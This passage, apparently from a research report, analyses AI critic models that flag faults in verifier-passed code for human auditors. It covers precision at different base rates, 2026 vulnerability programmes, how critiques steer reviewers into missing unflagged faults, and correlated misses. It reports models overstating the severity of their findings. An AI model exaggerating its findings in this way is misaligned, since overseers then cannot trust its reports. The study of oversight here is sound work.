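If a true finding saves the auditor 120 minutes, checking a claim takes 15, and a false alarm wastes another 10, then a claim is worth checking only if its chance of being right is at least 25/130, or about 19%. In the table of invented numbers, the fourth claim is just above this threshold and the fifth is below it, so the critic should stop at four, even though the average precision of all five claims is more than twice the threshold.

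The threshold depends heavily on $V$. If the auditor needs 50 minutes to check a claim, perhaps because it concerns an unfamiliar library, claims of that kind must be right at least 46% of the time. If the critic supplies an input that triggers the fault and the auditor can try it in two minutes, 9% is enough. So a developer who can't make the critic more accurate may still be able to make its claims worth reading by requiring a test input with each one.

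Trębacz notes that a correct comment about style can have negative value. So for an audit, $p$ should be the probability that the claim is both true and serious enough to affect the verdict. In the running case, $p$ is 30%, which is still above the threshold.

### When few of the passes are faulty

A critic's precision depends on how many faults there are to find. Suppose the verifier is good and only 20 of 1,000 passed solutions are faulty. The critic flags half of the faulty solutions and a tenth of the sound ones:

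| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 882 | 892 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 108 flags (9%) are right. At 15 minutes per flag, the auditor spends 27 hours to find 10 faults. Most flags are wrong even though the critic flags only 10% of sound solutions, because there are 49 sound solutions for every faulty one.

The same critic would be much more precise on a worse verifier. If 150 of the 1,000 passes were faulty, as in the running case, it would raise 75 correct flags and 85 false ones, a precision of 47%. So a precision figure from one set of code doesn't carry over to another. A critic tested on code chosen because it contains bugs will seem far more precise than it will be in an audit. Its flags also become less reliable as the developer repairs the verifier, even if the critic doesn't change.

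Whether 9% is too low depends on how much time finding a fault saves. With the times used above, it is too low, because the 10 true findings save 20 hours, while checking takes 27 and the false alarms waste another 16. To reach the break-even point of 19%, the critic would have to flag no more than about 4% of sound solutions. At 9%, the flags would break even if finding a fault saved 260 minutes instead of 120.

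An auditor without a critic would do far worse, however. Reading all 1,000 solutions at 50 minutes each would take 833 hours. If the auditor caught two thirds of the faults, that would be about 62 hours per fault found, compared with 2.7 hours when working from the flags. For a developer that has decided to look for faults, the flags save a lot of time even at 9% precision, though the 10 unflagged faults remain.

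Until recently, a critic that flagged only a tenth of sound code would have been a good one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) tested two general models on 164 correct reference solutions to short Python exercises. GPT-4o rejected 58% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 33%. Both models are now well out of date, and the prompt asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect on every program, which gave them no way to express doubt.

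### Whether an audit needs precision or recall

OpenAI prefers precision in the reviewer its engineers use because, according to Trębacz, people bypass a slow or noisy tool, and a reviewer can't help if nobody reads its comments. The developers accepted a modest loss of recall to gain engineers' trust. The reviewer can also be instructed to report only the most certain and critical problems or everything it finds.

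OpenAI wants high recall from automated checks during training and will tolerate over-sensitive ones, because no engineer has to read each objection. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz warns against using one model for both jobs because they require different priorities.

In an audit, as in training, the critic can have the full task description and the tests, and a missed fault defeats the purpose. But a person has to read every claim, so false alarms take up working hours.

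An audit that aims to find faults to repair should lean towards recall because, as the base-rate example shows, searching unaided takes so long that even imprecise flags save time. But precision matters more when claims are hard for auditors to check. An auditor who has to investigate nine false alarms properly for every fault may tire, and may then begin to dismiss true claims as well.

Estimating the error rate is harder, because missed faults make the estimate too low while spurious claims that the auditor accepts make it too high. In the example, suppose the auditor confirms all 10 true flags and wrongly accepts a tenth of the 98 false ones. The auditor then reports about 20 faults in 1,000, which is the right number, but half of the reported faults don't exist and half of the real ones are missing. A developer who acted on that report would also tighten the verifier against sound solutions.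 Wrongly accepted flags hardly matter when faults are common, but at a base rate of 2% they can make up half of the reported faults.

Developers can sometimes improve precision without losing recall. When OpenAI gave its reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Extra computation at review time also mostly reduced false alarms. An audit usually has time for both, because nobody is waiting to merge the code.

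### How precise critics are in 2026

The largest recent figures on how often people confirm a model's claims come from software security, where companies have used their newest models to look for faults in open-source code and then paid experts to check the results. This task differs from auditing a verifier, but in both, a model claims a fault and a person has to decide whether it exists.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its scans of more than 1,000 projects, reports 23,019 vulnerabilities claimed by Claude Mythos Preview, which rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202 and found 90.6% to be real. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 candidates of all severities from several Claude models. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed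 6,009, or 94.2%.

That is far above the 9% in the base-rate example, probably for more than one reason. Old, widely used programs may contain many undiscovered faults, which raises the precision of any search. Many of the candidates are also crashes, which the firms can reproduce, and a claim backed by a working crash is less likely to be false than a comment on a line of code.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines the 94.2% rate generously, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates and prioritized the most serious, so the rate for the rest could differ. Anthropic has sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without this check and says they may contain false positives.

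Models now seem to exaggerate real faults more often than they invent them. In the May figures, reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the 1,752 claims as high or critical. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had said, about three times the 165 that weren't valid. An outside comparison by Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also suggests exaggeration. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but his comparison uses Anthropic's published ledger.

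Garrity also doubts the headline rate, because the ledger then listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate (247) than as fixed (202). But withdrawal doesn't show that a claim was false, because by Anthropic's definition a withdrawn entry may duplicate a known issue or have moved to a new entry after an edit. His other example counts more against Anthropic. Of five findings reported to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five claims are too few to estimate a rate, but the base-rate argument predicts poor precision in code that has been examined many times, as curl's has.

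In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had withheld the details and that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since published more of its ledger, and by November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported. Maintainers are short of time, so slow patching is compatible with high precision, but it means the confirmation rate still depends mainly on firms that Anthropic engaged.

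OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which describes a similar programme run with the security company Trail of Bits, gives a less favourable account, reporting that frontier models produce "a high volume of false positives". In one of the programme's pipelines, a candidate must pass two automated false-positive checks and a duplicate check before it reaches an engineer. Trail of Bits engineers then reviewed every issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, reproducing the evidence, comparing the finding with the project's own documentation and reassessing its severity. Neither company describes its filtering in enough detail to show whether OpenAI's models are less precise than Anthropic's or whether the two companies count false positives at different stages.

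Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that most of the effort now comes after finding a bug, beginning with confirming it. Without guidance, models rated everything as critical. Project-specific documentation helped most, including a statement of which attacks the project is meant to withstand. One cryptography library's security documentation was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. An auditor could similarly give the critic the task's specification and the rule for what counts as a fault, which should remove many nitpicks before anyone has to read them.

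Trail of Bits doesn't publish a rate of false positives either. By November, its *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases, and maintainers had merged fixes for 472 of them. Its *Issues found* explains that such totals include reports closed during triage, so they are a poor measure of precision. The maintainers' comments are favourable, as one would expect on the programme's own site. One maintainer says that other AI-generated reports, by contrast, were "typically right about there being a bug" but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Those reports would score well on precision, but the maintainer would still have to work out whether the bug mattered.

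### Why a code change doesn't prove a comment right

Checking thousands of claims by hand takes a lot of work, so companies often count how many comments lead to a change in the code. When OpenAI's reviewer comments, authors respond with a change 52.7% of the time. Trębacz reports a rate of 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people.

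These rates don't measure precision, because authors may ignore a correct comment when the fix isn't worth the trouble, and may act on a false one when a small edit is quicker than an argument. Codex also often helps make the change, so in some cases the same model writes the comment and helps address it.

A programmer in a hurry might respond to the spurious claim about `..` by adding a line that refuses any path containing two consecutive dots. The comment would then count as addressed, but the function would still open `/safedir_private/keys.txt` and would now refuse a legitimate file called `/safedir/notes..txt`. An auditor who ran the critic's example before changing anything would have seen that the original code already refused it.

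## How a critique changes where people look

Even a critique that is entirely true can lead an auditor to miss a fault. Suppose the critic comments only that the error message in the `startswith()` solution could expose sensitive details. The auditor reads the `except` block, agrees with the comment, decides the problem is too minor to fail the solution, and passes it. Without the critique, the auditor might have spent that time on the path check.

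Steering is this shift of a person's search towards the places a critique mentions and away from the rest. In the formula for recall, steering lowers $u$, the auditor's recall on unnamed faults, below the unaided rate $r$. A more precise critic makes fewer spurious claims that an auditor might believe, but it doesn't obviously steer less. It could steer more, since auditors have more reason to rely on a critic that is nearly always right.

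What a critique leaves out can also affect auditors who do look in the right place. An auditor might notice the `startswith()` line, have some doubt about it, and let it go because the critique commented on the code just below but not on that line. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* separates searching from deciding for people who look for tumours with computer prompts. A prompt probably draws search to one area at the expense of others, and it can also change the decision about a mass the person has already found. In one experiment, people mistook cancers for benign masses more often when a prompt was wrong, though the same laboratory hasn't seen this in all its experiments.

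In a pass-or-fail audit, a critique's effect on where the auditor looks matters mainly when the critique identifies no fault that decides the verdict. If the critic identifies the `startswith()` problem, the solution fails, and overlooking a second fault doesn't change the estimated error rate, although the developer loses a chance to repair the verifier. The estimate becomes less accurate when a faulty solution comes with a critique that contains only nitpicks, only spurious claims, or nothing.

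### Developers with no review, a GPT-4 review or a perfect one

The most direct evidence on code comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, the 2024 experiment in which a model's review helped experts find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious issues they found. Its 29 participants had a median of ten years' programming experience, and all but one worked as professional developers. They reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator and a noughts-and-crosses game. The researchers injected 48 issues across the twelve programs, avoiding any that would be very easy to spot, such as bugs that crash the program.

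The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- Some developers reviewed the program with no assistance.
- Others started from a review by GPT-4, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.
- The rest started from a planted review that named every injected issue. The researchers wrote it themselves, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told participants that it was automatically generated.

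| | No review | GPT-4 review | Planted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
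| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average. (The mean counts in the table give 81%, which is compatible with 89% if the latter averages each review's own percentage.) The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Even the perfect review saved no time, probably because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

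GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the injected issues on average, but developers who started from them found no more issues than those who started without a review. One issue GPT-4 missed was in a program that converts numbers between bases. The program used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal output, so it would print 255 as 377 instead of FF.

Developers working alone found half of all issues. If those who read GPT-4's review had also found half of the issues it missed, they would have ended up with about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). They ended up with about 50%, so they found only around one in seven of the issues it missed. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with a mean, but the gap is large. The researchers attribute it to bias from reading the review first.

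Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 mostly named issues that developers would have found anyway. The issues it missed would then be hard for people too, and developers working alone might also have found only one in seven of them. The reported results pool all of the injected issues, so they can't distinguish this explanation from steering. The researchers would need to compare how often each group found the issues that GPT-4 missed.

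The counts of other issues are only weak evidence of steering. Developers working alone reported 7.7 issues, of which about two would have been injected, leaving five to six others. Those with the planted review added 5.6 issues of their own, so a short, accurate critique doesn't seem to have reduced how many other issues they reported. Those with GPT-4's review added only 4.7, but its longer list probably included some issues they would otherwise have reported themselves.

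The experiment was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding an injected issue is almost exactly zero, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about halving the odds to about doubling them. A developer who finds half of the issues alone might therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with the review. The researchers warn that the study may be underpowered.

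Most of the injected issues were problems of structure or documentation, which wouldn't make a program fail an audit. Only 22% of the issues injected into the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs were functional defects. The evidence that GPT-4's extra issues were minor comes from two outside developers, who rated severity from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the injected issues, 1.8 for the extra issues that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for GPT-4's extra issues. The two raters seldom disagreed strongly, but their overall agreement was modest.

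The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a prompt that asked only for a detailed review. A current model would miss fewer faults, but the ones it missed would probably be harder to find, and auditors who had learned to trust it might search for them less. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

### How reviewers became more alike

The line counts are better evidence that reviewers' comments overlapped more when they had GPT-4's help. Each review covered about as many lines with that help as without it, but the 24 reviews together covered 371 distinct lines instead of 484.

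For example, three developers who reviewed the Java version of the number converter without help raised a total of eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented. Three developers who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues in total, and one of them raised none.

Some of this overlap comes from copying. Developers who reviewed the same program in the GPT-4 condition all started from the same text and kept most of it, so their reviews would have been similar even if each had searched the rest of the program as carefully as they would have without it. But if they had searched that carefully, the copied comments should have added to their own, and the reviews should have covered more lines. The reviews were the same size, which suggests that the copied comments replaced some that the developers would otherwise have written.

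That inference depends on the reviews being the same size, and the measurement is noisy. The estimated difference is about five more lines per review with GPT-4's help, with a standard error of twelve. The total of 371 lines is a single count with no uncertainty interval, and 24 reviews of twelve programs means only about two reviewers per program. The figures also count only lines that received comments, so they leave out code that a developer read closely and found nothing wrong with.

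Developers given the planted reviews, which named the most serious issues, also commented on fewer distinct lines as a group (407) than unaided developers did. The unaided developers commented on 263 lines that nobody in either of the other groups mentioned. Some of those comments were probably worth having, since the additional issues the unaided developers found were slightly more serious than GPT-4's.

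### When an existing comment helps

A comment can also direct people to faults that it doesn't mention. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, gave 85 developers a code change that contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Roughly half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the matching pair. The researchers then counted who found the other two bugs. They used two different code changes:

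| Comment shown | Bug still to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing check for a null parameter | Another of the same kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| A missing check for a null parameter | A wrong result in a corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| A wrong result in a corner case | Another of the same kind | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| A wrong result in a corner case | A null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

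Only the effect in the first row is statistically significant, and it is large. Many developers don't check parameters for null values (empty references, which crash a Java program that tries to use them) because they expect the calling code to have done so. A comment about one such bug reminded them to look for others. The corner-case comment had no clear effect, presumably because reviewers look for that kind of bug anyway.

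Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The evidence that comments act as reminders is strong, but the evidence that they don't distract is much weaker. In both code changes, developers who saw a comment were slightly less likely to find the unrelated bug. Across the two changes, 27 of 43 found it with a comment and 30 of 42 without, a difference of 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample with the same proportions would still have shown at most a trivial effect, but a loss of 9 points, if real, would matter in an audit.

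Steering should also be weaker in the experiment than in an audit with a critic. Developers saw one comment from a human colleague, and the researchers asked them to continue the review and find as many bugs as possible. A critique with nine comments looks much more like the result of a thorough search than a single comment does, so its reader has more reason to think that the remaining code is sound.

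Critiques could also help by reminding auditors what to look for. An auditor who has read a critique about a `startswith()` mistake may look for the same mistake in the next twenty solutions, including those where the critic missed it. This should help most with kinds of mistakes that programmers rarely think about.

### Missing prompts on mammograms

Radiology has the longest record of research on what people do when an automated assistant misses something. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer, and the person reading the films then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The marks, called prompts, are like a critique that lists locations without explanations.

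A British trial of one such tool, R2 ImageChecker, found no significant effect on readers' average performance. But the tool missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to study what happens when prompts are wrong. So Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). It had put no marks on nine of those 20 and had marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty readers judged the cases with the tool's output. These readers did so poorly that the researchers then asked 19 others to judge the same films without it.

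| Correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The biggest difference is on cancers the tool did not mark, where readers with the tool were right less than half as often as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, according to experienced readers who knew where to look. Excluding those six, readers were right on 33% of unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it, which is still a significant difference.

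The comparison wasn't randomised, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with prompts also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers and recalled fewer healthy patients, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anybody. But a general reluctance of that size wouldn't account for the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers, so some of the excess is probably due to the missing prompts.

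Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Readers may have searched a film less carefully when it had no marks, or they may have seen something suspicious and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The tool put about two marks on the average case, most of them false alarms, so a film with no marks stood out. Readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's output, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the effect.

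Readers also didn't seem to notice how much worse the tool had become. All of them had used it in the earlier trial, where it missed around 30% of the cancers, compared with two thirds here. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its prompts had become more useful.

Other studies suggest the same. Patient Care, a medical trade publication, reports one in which a computer marked some cancers and missed others. Doctors found 37.4% of the cancers it missed when working without its help and 30.1% when working with it. Their detection rate for the cancers it marked hardly changed (82.7% without help and 83.1% with it). *The message matters* summarises several later experiments in which people missed more cancers when prompts failed to highlight them than when they had no prompts.

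An average can hide such effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the tool. For the 44 less discriminating readers, prompts raised the share of easier cancers they recalled by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, prompts lowered the share of harder cancers they recalled by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7).

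The second figure needs some caution because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the groups after looking at the data and identified the six best readers from their performance without prompts. Some of those six will have been lucky on that occasion and would have done worse on a second reading even without the tool's prompts. Without prompts, the six recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%, so a fall of 11 points would only bring them level with the others. The researchers don't think luck had much influence, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to the share of cancers they recalled.

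They also found that the tool and the readers had trouble with the same cancers. The tool correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so it usually didn't mark the cancers readers most needed help with. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi treat the reader and the tool as two parts of one system, and argue that the system's reliability often depends on the two being different.

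These tools are more than twenty years old, and looking at a film isn't the same as reading code. The results provide little evidence of how well current software would do in a clinic. They are more useful as evidence of how trained people respond when a familiar assistant finds nothing.

An auditor can reasonably be somewhat reassured when the critic flags nothing. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 passed solutions were faulty, and 10 of those were among the 892 that the critic didn't flag. An auditor who saw no flag would be right to lower the estimated chance of a fault from 2% to 1.1%, but should not treat it as zero, because half the faults are in the unflagged group. A good critic will often return an empty critique, so auditors will get used to passing solutions that have one.

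### Recording where reviewers look

Eye tracking is more direct evidence of where reviewers look than their comments and verdicts are. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used it to study a simpler cue than a critique, a label attributing code to AI. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with its label, and others saw it without.

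Participants spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, was about the same with or without the label. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code, so asking people about their criteria wouldn't have revealed the extra time.

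The labels changed how long people looked, even though they didn't indicate that anything was wrong. A comment pointing out a possible fault should attract at least as much attention. But Khojah and colleagues didn't assess how many of the injected faults participants found, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra attention was useful. An earlier eye-tracking study they cite found that reviewers who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs.

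A similar experiment could test steering with a current critic. Researchers would plant faults that the critic is known to miss, show the critique to a random half of the reviewers, and record how long each reviewer looked at the faulty lines. The share of those faults that each group found would give $u$ and $r$ directly. The viewing times would help show whether reviewers with the critique never looked at a fault or looked at it and dismissed it.

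### Several auditors with the same critique

Developers can assign several auditors to the same solutions so that one catches what another misses. This works best when their misses are unrelated, but giving them all the same critique tends to make them miss more of the same errors.

In the running case, an auditor finds 10 of the 15 faults alone, or 11 of the 12 named faults and one of the other three with the critique. Suppose these rates hold for every auditor, and that a fault counts as found if anybody reports it:

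| Number of auditors | No critique, unrelated misses | Same critique, otherwise unrelated misses | Same critique, identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 89% | 91% | 80% |
| 3 | 96% | 94% | 80% |

A single auditor does better with the critique than without it. With three auditors, that advantage is gone, even if the critique affects each of them separately, because all three search less for the same three faults. If the critique leads them all to overlook exactly the same faults, the second and third auditors find nothing the first one missed.

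The figures in the column without a critique are too optimistic, because some faults are hard for everyone to find, so unaided auditors will tend to miss the same ones. The critique could therefore still help when there are three or more auditors, but each additional auditor who reads it will usually add less than the single-auditor figures suggest.

The same problem affects averages. Suppose $n$ auditors each estimate how many of the passes are false. If their errors are equally large and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average from

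$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent auditors. With $\rho = 0.2$, three auditors are worth 2.1 independent ones. If reading the same critique raises $\rho$ to 0.6, they are worth 1.4. Both correlations are invented, and the line counts from the code-review experiment can't supply real ones, because they measure overlap in comments and not in errors.

Agreement between auditors also becomes less informative. Suppose three people pass the `startswith()` solution, and each had a one in three chance of missing the fault. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in 27, so three passes would be good evidence that the solution is sound. But if all three read the comment about the error message and spent their time on the `except` block, the chance that they all miss the fault could be nearly as high as the chance that a single auditor does.

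## What it means for an audit to be independent of the verifier

Auditors who read the same critique tend to miss the same faults, and they may also come to miss the faults that the verifier misses. The second problem is more serious in an audit of passes, because the verifier has already missed every fault in the sample.

An audit is independent of the verifier if, among real faults, the chance that the auditor misses one does not depend on whether the verifier missed it:

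$$P(\text{auditor misses} \mid \text{verifier missed}) = P(\text{auditor misses} \mid \text{verifier caught})$$

Auditors who are shown only passes never see the faults that the verifier caught, so the right-hand side describes how they would do if the sample also included rejected solutions. An equivalent condition is that the auditor has the same recall on false passes as on faults in general. A developer who measures an auditor's recall on planted bugs and applies that figure to an audit relies on this condition.

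Strigini and colleagues use the same condition for a person reading mammograms with a detection tool, where the tool that may fail also advises the reader. An audit with critiques involves two automated systems, the critic and the verifier, and the definition concerns only the verifier. An auditor can rely heavily on the critic and still be independent of the verifier, provided the critic's misses are unrelated to the verifier's.

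### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 of 10,000 solutions are faulty. Models easily detect the faults in 600 of these (model-easy) and usually miss the faults in the other 400 (model-hard). The verifier catches 90% of the model-easy faults and 10% of the model-hard ones, and it passes all 9,000 sound solutions.

The verifier therefore misses 60 model-easy faults and 360 model-hard ones, so 420 of its 9,420 passes are false, a false-pass rate of 4.5%. Model-hard faults account for 86% of these false passes, up from 40% of the faults at the start.

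The critic has the same catch rates as the verifier and never flags sound work. Its recall on all faults is 58%. Among the false passes, it flags 54 of the 60 model-easy faults and 36 of the 360 model-hard ones, for a recall of 21% (90 of 420). Its catch rate for each kind of fault is unchanged, but its recall here is lower because the verifier has already removed most of the model-easy faults.

An unaided auditor finds half of the faults the critic flags and half of those it misses. An auditor who sees the critique confirms 95% of the correct flags, but searches less where the critic flagged nothing and finds only 30% of the faults it missed.

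| | All 1,000 faults | The 420 false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Critic flags | 580 (58%) | 90 (21%) |
| Unaided auditor finds | 500 (50%) | 210 (50%) |
| Assisted auditor finds, among flagged faults | 551 | 85.5 |
| Assisted auditor finds, among unflagged faults | 126 | 99 |
| Assisted auditor finds, in total | 677 (68%) | 184.5 (44%) |

The critique raises the auditor's recall on faults in general from 50% to 68%, but lowers it on false passes from 50% to 44%. An experiment on a general collection of faulty code would show only the first change. In terms of the definition, the assisted auditor misses 15% of the faults that the verifier caught and 56% of those that the verifier missed.

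How much searching would the assisted auditor have to keep up to do as well as the unaided one? Let $c$ be the critic's recall on false passes, $v$ the share of its correct flags that the auditor accepts and $r$ the unaided auditor's recall. The two auditors find equally many false passes when the assisted auditor's recall on unflagged faults is

$$u^* = \frac{r - cv}{1 - c}$$

Here that threshold is about 38%, or three quarters of the unaided rate. Faults in general have no such threshold. An auditor who looked only at the critic's flags would still find 551 of the 1,000 faults, compared with 500 for the unaided auditor. A study of faults in general can therefore make the critique look helpful no matter how little its readers search for themselves.

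### How shared difficulty leads to shared misses

Within each kind of fault, the example treats the critic's misses as unrelated to the verifier's. The two still miss many of the same faults, because both find the same kind difficult. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general result for any two ways of looking for faults. Write $m_V(i)$ for the chance that the verifier misses fault $i$ and $m_A(i)$ for the chance that the auditor misses it. Averaging over all faults,

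$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar m_V\,\bar m_A + \operatorname{cov}(m_V, m_A)$$

The product is what independence would give. The covariance is positive when the faults that one checker tends to miss are also the ones the other tends to miss. These are the results for the 1,000 faults in the example, with the verifier's average miss rate at 42%:

| Second checker | Its average miss rate | Faults both would miss if independent | Added by the covariance | Faults both miss |
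|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 42% | 176 | 154 | 330 |
| Unaided auditor | 50% | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Assisted auditor | 32% | 136 | 100 | 236 |

The assisted auditor has the lowest miss rate of the three and still lets more false passes through than the unaided auditor does.

The identity assumes that for any particular fault, whether one checker misses it doesn't change the other's chance of missing it. Littlewood and colleagues call this conditional independence and warn that it doesn't imply independence overall. If a check has missed a fault, the fault was probably difficult, so the next check is more likely to miss it too. When a check repeats the first one, the covariance equals the variance of the miss rates, which can't be negative. This applies to the critic in the example, which has the same catch rates as the verifier.

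The covariance can also be negative. In an experiment on railway signalling software, students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs. Of those whose results the researchers used, 27 read the code and 36 ran functional tests. In the second program, 15% of the code readers missed one particular fault, compared with 94% of the testers. For another fault, the rates were 81% and 28%. On average the readers missed 44% of the faults and the testers 49%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%. Multiplying the two groups' miss rates for each fault and averaging the products gives 17.9%. Two code readers would miss 25.3%, so a tester is a better partner for a code reader than a second reader is, despite missing slightly more alone. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so a reader and a tester together would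 miss 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence. That was still fewer than the 23.5% that two code readers would miss.

The unaided auditor in the example is exactly independent because they find both kinds of fault equally often. Real auditors will find one kind more often than the other. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection* that the mammogram readers tended to miss the same cancers as the tool even when they worked without it. Taking the critique away therefore removes one source of dependence but may leave others.

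### Accuracy, separate organisations and disagreement

Independence and accuracy are different properties. An auditor who finds 10% of the model-easy faults and 10% of the model-hard ones is independent of the verifier but misses 378 of the 420 false passes. One who finds 95% of the model-easy faults and 80% of the model-hard ones misses only 75, despite not being independent.

In auditing standards, independence usually means that the auditor belongs to a separate organisation and has no stake in the result. This protects an audit against pressure to reach a convenient answer, but it doesn't change which faults are hard to see. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* starts from a 1985 result by Eckhardt and Lee that programs written by separate teams still fail together more often than statistical independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding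 Agents* (2026) reports the same problem for coding agents, with 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115. Auditors from an outside firm who read a model-written critique could easily be less statistically independent of the verifier than the developer's own staff working without one.

Disagreement with the verifier is also a poor sign of independence. An auditor who failed half of the 9,420 passes by tossing a coin would disagree with the verifier 4,710 times. That auditor would satisfy the definition, which covers only real faults, but about 4,500 of the rejections would be of sound work. In the example, the unaided auditor agrees with the verifier on 97.8% of passes and the assisted auditor on 98.0%, and those figures don't show which audit was independent.

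### Correcting the auditor's count

An auditor who misses faults will report too few, and there is a standard correction for this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, and the arithmetic is the same for people. For an audit it becomes

$$\text{false-pass rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

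Specificity is the share of sound work that the auditor passes. Both auditors in the example pass all of it, so the corrected rate is the reported rate divided by recall. The unaided auditor reports 2.2% of passes as faulty, and dividing by 50% gives 4.5%, which is the correct rate.

The assisted auditor reports a false-pass rate of 2.0%. The developer has measured this auditor's recall on faults in general, which is 68%, so it divides by that and gets 2.9%. The correct divisor is the auditor's recall on false passes, which is 44%, but the developer hasn't measured it. The estimate therefore leaves out about a third of the false passes.

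Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies the same mistake with model judges. Developers can label less data by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for other models' answers, but the rates may not hold for those answers. Fiedler summarises a judge by $J$, its recall plus its specificity minus one, and shows that when two models are compared, the bias from mismatched error rates grows as $1/J$. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and a comparison that reused a single calibration ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In the worked example, the assisted auditor's $J$ is 0.68 on faults in general and 0.44 on false passes.

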